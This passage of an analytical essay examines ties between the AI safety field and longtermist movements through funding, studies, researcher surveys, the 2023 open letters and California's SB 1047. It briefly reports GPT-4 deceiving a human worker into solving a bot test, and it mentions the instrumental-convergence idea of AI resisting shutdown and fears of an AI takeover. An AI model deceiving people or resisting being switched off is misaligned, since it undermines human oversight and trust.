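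The conclusion follows only if the people who control such a system want posthumans, and posthumans displace biological people instead of living beside them. Musk's remark is evidence that he wants posthumans. Amodei's prediction that uploading will be possible is weaker evidence, since he could believe that without wanting everyone uploaded. The movements' own texts differ on displacement. Goertzel offered an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to leave biology behind, which implies that others may stay biological. Torres could reply that those who stayed would have no power over vastly faster minds, and longtermists who worry about misaligned AI can hardly dismiss that.

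The word "aligned" also changes meaning in the argument. In 2023 Torres described a value-aligned AGI as one that does what we say. Such a system would replace humanity only if the people giving the orders asked for that, or for something that led to it. The danger would then come from those people, and governments could reduce it by giving the public a say over what a superintelligence is for.

According to Torres, Bostrom first defined existential risk in 2002 in terms of transhumanist goals, so that the catastrophe is the loss of a posthuman future. Under that definition, the disappearance of biological humans need not count as a catastrophe if the right successors take over. Two people could therefore sign the same statement against extinction while disagreeing about whether their grandchildren should be human, a difference that outsiders would find harder to see. Torres addressed the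 article to journalists, who could ask the heads of AI companies whether they mean the survival of biological humans or of their successors.

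## How close the AI safety field is to these ideologies

Torres's claim that the leading AI companies came out of the TESCREAL movements concerns a few dozen founders and investors. The AI safety field is much larger, and its ties to these movements are easier to measure because its main funders publish their grants and researchers have studied its forums, its papers and its members' opinions.

### Who pays

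Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few people with links to effective altruism. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, and has recommended tens of millions of dollars in grants in a single year. The FTX Future Fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and lasted nine months. These are some of the payments that matter most to the argument, including two investments in Anthropic:

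| Date | Source | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million |
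| May 2021 | Investors led by Tallinn, including Moskovitz | Anthropic | $124 million |
| April 2022 | Investors led by Bankman-Fried | Anthropic | $580 million |
| February to June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | More than 250 grants and investments, in AI and other causes | $132 million |

The grant to OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy more influence than its size suggests. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the non-profit received only about $135 million in donations, more than a fifth of it from Open Philanthropy. The funder said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few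 funders disclose a conflict of interest so plainly, and this one is good evidence of how small the AI safety world was in 2017. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

That influence had limits. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted with the majority in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

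Anthropic's early money came largely from people close to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in the second round. But by the end of 2024 Amazon alone had committed $8 billion, more than eleven times as much as the first two rounds together. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares that year to repay creditors. The early investors may have helped shape the company's purpose, but they are no longer its main source of money.

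The Future Fund announced in February 2022 that it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Its staff resigned in November as FTX collapsed. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) credits Bankman-Fried's money with helping to bring the field's ideas into the mainstream. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, lead researcher Shazeda Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors in 2022 why the study would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year. The community grew instead. The field evidently survived the loss of one very rich donor, but this is a weak test of whether it could survive without any, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were still giving.

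A grant is better evidence of what the funder hoped to get than of what the recipient believes. Ahmed described computer science professors who used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. A count of believers based on grants or merchandise would include both groups.

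Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre in the table, warned publicly about superintelligent machines in a 2014 newspaper article with the physicist Stephen Hawking, two years before Open Philanthropy's grant, so his belief came before the money. Selective funding normally works this way, and it can change a debate without changing anybody's mind. If a funder pays only for work on one danger, the researchers who already worried about that danger get students, time and travel, and those who worried about something else don't. Jacob Metcalf, a co-editor of the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, made this complaint to Hendrix, saying that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress and asking what other views might have had a hearing. He gave no source for the figure, but his objection would still hold if the true figure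 were half that.

### Forums, career advice and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues studied how people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety became one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods for deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined how this happens in online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

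They open with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job at a company building language models, where she keeps reading safety papers on the forums that led her there. Her friends, career advice and technical reading all come from the same network, so it would be hard to say at which step anybody persuaded her. The researchers argue that such people now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community continuing influence on public debate.

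*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, summarises the study as an ethnography. It highlights close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence on policy. The danger is a monoculture, in which everybody makes the same mistake because they learned from the same people. The paper proposes turning informal habits into rules. For example, members now share ideas on forums by custom, but the code would require them to publish their research materials so that outsiders could check the claims.

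Prizes are a good place to look for signs of a monoculture, since whoever judges a contest decides what a good argument is. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its estimate that, if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. It then offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would move the estimate a long way in either direction. Inviting such challenges is unusual for a supposed monoculture. But a critic who thought the estimate meaningless, because there is no record of similar events to base it on, would have found it hard to win by supplying a better one. FTX failed before the contest closed.

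Ahmed's team started from the places where members of the community gather. This method suits the question of how a community sustains itself, but it can't show how much of the AI safety field belongs to that community. It would miss someone who came to the same worry through a robotics laboratory and never read the forums. The study also had sympathetic reviewers. It appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as *The TESCREAL bundle*, and Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Burrell and Metcalf defended this by saying that earlier reviewers had objected to any paper that named power as a problem.

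People in the field disagree more than descriptions of it as a monoculture suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard positions than expected and found experts split on many important questions. Because the sample was small and chosen by one interviewer, it shows that dissent exists among people the field regards as experts, but not how common it is.

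The field has also outgrown its original institutions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it developed outside universities and most academics long saw it as fringe, but it is now gaining ground in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Most of those applicants can't have been members of the old network, though the programme may still favour those who sound like members. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a 2026 sociology conference, traces collaborations in the field and finds that people with mixed credentials connect its academic and commercial parts.

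*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at the main AI conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, and 1,282, or 6.4%, in 2025. Almost all the safety papers (97.1%) appeared at mainstream conferences, and only 63 at the three that specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI. Research on racial harm hasn't become mainstream in the same way. The four big machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, carried 30 papers on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics. A paper on making a chatbot resist malicious requests counts as safety research whether or not its authors have ever thought about extinction, so this growth is better evidence that the subject has become respectable than that longtermism has spread.

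### Whether the two fields read each other

How often AI safety papers cite critics in AI ethics is one measure of how closed the field is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 60% of safety papers never refer to the ethics field, while 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety, so ethics is the more insular field by this measure. A further 34% of safety papers and 21% of ethics papers mention the other field without engaging with it in any depth.

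Among ethics papers that refer to safety, 5.5% reject its whole framing, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Of the safety papers that refer to ethics, 0.9% are as hostile to ethics. Safety researchers more often list ethical concerns beside their own without discussing them further, which is more polite but may not involve any more thought. The two fields engage with each other most often on "value alignment", the problem of getting a system to act on human values, where ethics researchers ask whose values those would be. None of the papers that bridge the fields or attack the other side deals with making systems robust against hostile inputs, which is the subject of about a fifth of the rest.

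When the two researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the AI model that sorted the papers was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of that improvement may have come from the model's reasons swaying them. The share of papers that never mention the other field is more reliable, because measuring it takes less judgement.

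Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship instead of citations because they considered citations a noisier sign of real contact. Their network shows a gap between the two fields. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics authors are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random.

Their other main claim, that contact between the fields depends on a few people, is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. When the labels are shuffled at random, the figure is still 52.9%. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates the routes through that top 1%, but it does the same in the shuffled network. Most academic networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one does so only slightly more.

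Neither paper recorded anybody's beliefs or funding. Funding would be fairly easy to add, because authors usually name their funders in their papers. If safety papers funded by Coefficient Giving or Tallinn cited ethics research less often than those funded by government grants, that would suggest the funders' community helps keep the fields apart. If there were no difference, ordinary academic specialisation would be the better explanation.

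### How many AI researchers worry

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that concern about extinction extends well beyond the safety field. Most of the experts in Field's 2025 survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea from AI safety that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The people least worried were also the least familiar with such concepts. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or only people already inclined to worry may read them, and a survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

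In the largest survey, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, a response rate of about 15%. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median respondent said 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome arising from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. Failure of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself, and respondents were plainly giving rough impressions. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

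Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody who ignored the invitation held this view, 38% of the 15% who replied is about 6% of everyone invited, or roughly a thousand researchers. The true share is presumably higher. Safety specialists alone could account for that 6%, since their papers made up 6.4% of the conference total in 2025. But if the researchers who didn't reply were even half as likely as respondents to hold the view, the share would be about 22%, which is too many to be specialists alone.

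Grace's 2022 survey had 738 replies, a response rate of 17%, and the same medians of 5% and 10%. In 2016 she and her colleagues received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%, and asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. The median chance of an "extremely bad" result, with extinction as the example, was again 5%. Because that median was the same before and after the rise and fall of FTX and the arrival of ChatGPT, it doesn't look like the product of a funding campaign. But people may write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

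The surveys also come from within the network. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, developed alongside Yudkowsky's institute and has taken money from Open Philanthropy. These ties affect which questions researchers get asked, but they can't have determined the answers, since most respondents had no connection with either organisation.

### What divides the worried from the rest

If longtermism made people worry about AI, worried and unworried experts should disagree about values, such as how much future generations count. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used AI models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. Claims about cause and effect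 made up 40.1% of these and forecasts 25.7%, both well above the shares expected from the mix of claims in the arguments. Values accounted for 11.1%, below the expected 16.6%.

One objection is that people leave their values unstated, but the method tries to fill in missing premises, and it found that values were the kind most often left implicit. The researchers also point to an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months working through their differences and ended up divided over much the same things. They make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and a guest on a popular podcast has reasons to choose arguments that appeal to a wide audience.

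The result is also weaker evidence against the TESCREAL thesis than it seems. Torres's "doomers" and accelerationists differ mainly over whether AGI will kill everyone, so a study of their arguments should find them disagreeing about forecasts. The study does count against the simpler idea that people fear AI because they have accepted longtermism, since nobody on the podcast needed to consider 10^58 future people to think that killing the eight billion alive today would be bad.

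Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are useful test cases because their ties to the movements differ. Hinton had few. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was technical. A thousand copies of the same neural network can each study different material, then average the adjustments they have made, so that every copy acquires what all of them learned. People can only pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is much slower. His former student Sutskever may well have influenced him, as Gebru suggests, but an engineer can assess the argument independently of that influence.

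Bengio had been in contact with the field for years before he began warning prominently about catastrophe in 2023. His Montreal institute received the Open Philanthropy grant of July 2017, partly for his own work, and in the same year he attended a conference on AI's long-term dangers that Max Tegmark's institute held at Asilomar in California. By his own account, ChatGPT changed his estimate of how soon machines might match human intelligence, from decades or even centuries to years or a few decades. He had the money, the acquaintances and the arguments for almost six years without being publicly alarmed, and then the technology changed. The earlier contact may still have mattered, by giving him a ready explanation of what to fear when his forecast changed. LeCun watched the same systems appear and wasn't alarmed, and grants and friendships don't explain that difference very well.

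The ties explain much better who was already working on the problem in 2015, when it could damage an academic career and hardly anyone else would fund it. They also explain much of the field's vocabulary and its habit of putting percentages on unprecedented events. They don't explain why a typical author at a machine-learning conference, with no Moskovitz grant or LessWrong account, puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty. Repeating the 2023 survey and also asking respondents whether they had ever taken part in these communities, and when they first took the risk seriously, would show how much of the worry came through the communities.

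## The open letters of 2023 and the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics

In the spring of 2023, the divide between AI safety and AI ethics became a public quarrel. ChatGPT had been out for a few months, journalists were asking how dangerous it was, and researchers from the two fields, who had mostly worked apart, gave different answers in three short texts.

### The call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and imposed by governments if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would agree on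 shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) named Tallinn and Tegmark as co-founders of the institute. Its largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

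The drafters asked whether people should automate even the fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilisation, and let machines fill the media with propaganda. Their remedies included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They didn't mention discrimination, surveillance, the pay of people who label data, or the use of other people's writing and art without permission.

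They also didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested measuring this by the computation used in a training run, which an inspector could at least have checked.

Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,500 professors signed the letter. The institute began checking signatures after it found that people had been adding false names, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Its page now shows 31,810 signatures.

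For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 of the early signatories to ask why they had signed. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had expected a pause, and a large majority did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed despite disagreeing with almost every line. Many had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their worries included manipulation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious.

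Only a quarter of the people approached for the study replied, and it was coursework that had not been peer-reviewed. Signatories with doubts may also have been more eager to explain themselves. Still, the study is good evidence against treating every signature as a belief that AI could cause human extinction, though both supporters and critics of the letter had reason to treat signatures that way.

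### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

The first footnote of the pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. The title compares language models to parrots because they string together likely words without understanding them. Gebru and her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. Their reply, which DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, supports some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021. It rejects the rest of the letter's framing in four steps.

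1. The dangers in the letter are hypothetical, and longtermists dwell on them while ignoring harm that is already happening. Companies exploit workers and take data to make their products, synthetic media spread prejudice and damage public information, and power is gathering in a few hands.
2. The drafters credit AI systems with powers they lack. Talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people think there is a sentient being behind the text, so they trust it too much.
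3. This language also shifts blame from companies to machines. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."
4. The race to build larger systems is a choice that companies make for profit, so society doesn't have to adapt to it. Lawmakers should force companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do. The people whom AI harms, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at borders, should have a say.

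The four went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it asks about propaganda and objects to leaving decisions about AI to unelected technology leaders. But they were right that it leaves out the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, and that its drafters treated future systems as the most urgent concern.

The second step combines a claim about competence with a claim about minds. The claim about competence is now harder to defend, because the bug-finding agent that Bengio and colleagues describe is competitive with people at some skilled work. The warning about minds still holds, since a system can be very good at a task without being sentient, and people may trust a competent chatbot even more readily than a poor one.

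The best practical point Gebru and her co-authors made was that losing control of a machine doesn't excuse the people who built it, although the pause letter's drafters had asked for liability too. If a dam bursts, its owner can't defend himself by saying that the water was out of control. A legislator could fully accept this point and still worry about systems that nobody can switch off.

The two sides also clashed over a footnote in which the drafters listed eugenics among the technologies with potentially catastrophic effects that society had managed to pause. The four replied that eugenics was a real harm and that people still practise it. Gebru was already tracing the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics, so she is unlikely to have seen its inclusion as a slip.

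On the day of the reply, the institute wrote that present harms were deeply concerning, that it had backed the European Union's AI Act and other efforts against them, and that work on present harms and work on future risks were not mutually exclusive. That October it joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in asking the United States for policies against both. This record is a fair answer to the accusation that the institute ignored present harms, but not to Mitchell's complaint, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted priorities and a view of AI that suited the institute's supporters.

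### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a 22-word statement. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The extinction statement's signatories were more powerful than those of the pause letter, which no executive of a leading AI company had supported. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who had signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The full list included professors at Chinese universities, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben,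 and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped measure how rarely the safety and ethics fields cite each other.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* does not call for any specific action. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that its preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of famous names removes much of that fear.

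The statement was only one sentence long, so it also avoided the problem that Struckman and Kupiec had found in the pause letter, which people could sign while disagreeing with almost every line. Its signatures are therefore better evidence of what people believed about extinction. They show less clearly what anybody was prepared to do about it, since a chief executive could sign and go on training the next model.

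The statement mentions no present harm from AI. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported critics' complaints about discriminatory algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. Hendrycks said in the press release, which was quoted less widely than the statement itself, that the industry was also grappling with immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use.

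### Can governments deal with both?

In June, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2023) replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that a responsible government has to regulate both kinds of risk, and that decisions about today's systems limit what people can do about later ones. Huw Price, a philosopher, had a stake in the argument because he used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

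Price's main point is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests the safety record of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even a one-in-10-million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths among eight billion people. A one-in-a-thousand chance, fifty times lower than the median answer in Grace's surveys of AI researchers, would mean eight million. Price concludes that people who dismiss the risk need a much stronger case than people who raise it. He says the editors of Nature had no body of expertise that could have supported their confidence in dismissing it.

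He anticipates the objection that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, which is Pascal's mugging again. He answers that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the experts who give numbers, but it won't persuade critics who find such numbers meaningless.

Whether a low bar is justified also depends on how much would be lost if the precaution proved unnecessary. Price cites emergency rooms, which treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a real one is so much worse, and criminal courts, which demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is terrible. Paying researchers to study loss of control resembles the emergency room case. A law that only the largest companies could afford to obey, or a long halt to useful research, is closer to the criminal court case. His principle is therefore a good reason to investigate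 the risk, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular remedy.

It also does not settle the distraction claim. Price admits that time and money are limited and recommends that the two groups work together, but experiments are needed to test whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

### Who gains from a warning

Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless those motives affect the credibility of the warning. The accusation that company leaders were advertising falls under this exception because it bears on their credibility.

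Altman had said that he was a little scared of the technology his company was selling. In *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a Los Angeles Times column published three days after the pause letter became public, Brian Merchant argued that such remarks help sales by making the public curious to try a supposedly terrifying product and making companies afraid that their competitors will adopt it first. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that this second fear drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s. Merchant said that anyone truly worried about the technology wouldn't attach it to a search engine with billions of potential users. Altman defended early release on the grounds that it lets a company make its mistakes while the stakes are fairly low.

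After the extinction statement, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested that the companies might also want influence over the law. *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that he called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered whether the publicity was connected to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and was then included when lawmakers wrote the rules. At least one of the centre's funders, Open Philanthropy, had no model to sell, although its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had a stake in Anthropic.

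Perrigo (2023) obtained the best documents on the companies' behaviour from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests, and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In June 2022 OpenAI staff told Commission officials they were worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency and human oversight. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk in itself. OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its comments. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI had opposed. A month earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. He had also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with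 the Act, but soon withdrew the threat.

The documents show that OpenAI publicly asked for rules on the most powerful systems while resisting some rules on the products it already had. This supports part of the accusation but doesn't show that talk of extinction won the concessions. OpenAI had made its case months before ChatGPT came out, using ordinary arguments about regulatory burden, and Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction.

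There is also some evidence of exaggeration. The document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 describes how the model deceived a human worker into solving an online test meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticises the company for leaving out the prompts and help that people gave the model. The omission made GPT-4 sound more independent than it was. Quanta adds that this was "perhaps" the best advertising money can't buy, which is a guess about motive.

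The accusation explains some signatures much better than others. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely, and academics who had no shares in AI companies gained little from the publicity beyond attention. Meta's leaders did not sign, although Meta also had AI to promote. The pause letter would have cost OpenAI money if companies had followed it. A pause might have helped Musk, who reportedly began backing a rival to ChatGPT soon after signing, though the institute argued that six months was too short for competitors to catch up.

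Merchant's account of fear as a sales tool also works better for jobs than for extinction. He pointed to a paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers estimating that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs. That estimate gives a manager a reason to buy the product before a competitor does, while a warning about extinction gives no particular reason to buy it. Sales presentations and investor letters from 2023 would help settle the matter, since extinction should appear in them if it was a marketing message.

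### What came of the demands

No laboratory announced the pause the institute had described, and no government imposed a moratorium. Reiner believed the companies had slowed a little, but he admitted that nobody could know.

The letter's other proposals had more success. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government, a requirement similar to the tracking the institute had asked for. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The extinction statement, which called only for the risk to be made a priority, also had some success. According to Price, the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held the first international AI summit in November 2023.

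Some of what Gebru and her co-authors wanted appeared in the Parliament's version of the AI Act, which required developers of large models to disclose any copyrighted material in their training data and to label their systems' output. Lawmakers had been working on the Act since long before the reply, so it would be wrong to credit the four with the result. Artists who wanted a say in how their work was used had already gone to court.

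By 2026 critics were still calling the warnings publicity, but the two camps had moved closer in places. In a declaration published that March, the Future of Life Institute warned against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, much as Gebru and her co-authors had. The institute had also replaced its request for a six-month pause with a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. That autumn employees of AI companies signed their own warning letter, which is harder to explain as publicity.

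## California's SB 1047 and the split inside Silicon Valley

The extinction statement did not commit the chief executives who signed it to any specific action. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have put legal duties on their companies. The bill divided people who had issued the same warnings the year before, and companies with very similar businesses.

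California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, at the end of August 2024. The votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopaedia entry on the act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models. Until 2027, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if that computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning (further training) of a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

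The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It could come from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also counted, as did other harms of similar severity. The bill did not cover discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers.

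A developer's main duties followed the life of a model:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan that explained how it would test for critical harm.
2. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
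3. Every year, it had to send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor.
4. After a safety incident, it had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. Employees punished for reporting a danger could seek a court order protecting them. The bill gave the general public no new right to sue.

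Earlier versions were stricter. A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, opposed the April version, which required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training. Anthropic (2024) described how legislators amended the bill in August, dropping a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and sharply narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had complained that executives would have to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, and that the fine-tuning rules applied regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost. Legislators removed the perjury clause and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

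### Who supported it and why

Most of those who took a position on the bill wrote to Wiener or Newsom. OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic sent their letters on 21 August. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) backed the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open software or open models, asked for changes. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted letters from Meta, Google and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Goldman (2024) reported the views of other academics in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

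| Who | Position | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener and the bill's co-sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode Justice | For | A "light touch" law that makes basic safety testing compulsory |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig | For | The next generation of AI poses severe risks, and the bill is the bare minimum |
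| Elon Musk | For, with hesitation | Governments should regulate AI like any other product that could endanger the public |
| More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies | For | The most powerful models may soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely" outweigh costs | Serious misuse may be one to three years away, and Congress probably won't act in time |
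| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Share the aim, want changes | The bill could harm the open-source community |
| OpenAI | Against | National security is a federal matter, and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation |
| Google | Against | California would become one of the world's worst places to develop AI |
| Meta | Against | Developers would have to meet standards that don't exist, which is unrealistic for open models |
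| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | The bill burdens start-ups, helps China catch up and duplicates existing criminal law |
| Y Combinator | Against | Vague wording would hurt California's technology industry |
| Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun | Against | The bill is neither simple nor narrow. Ng would regulate harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography |

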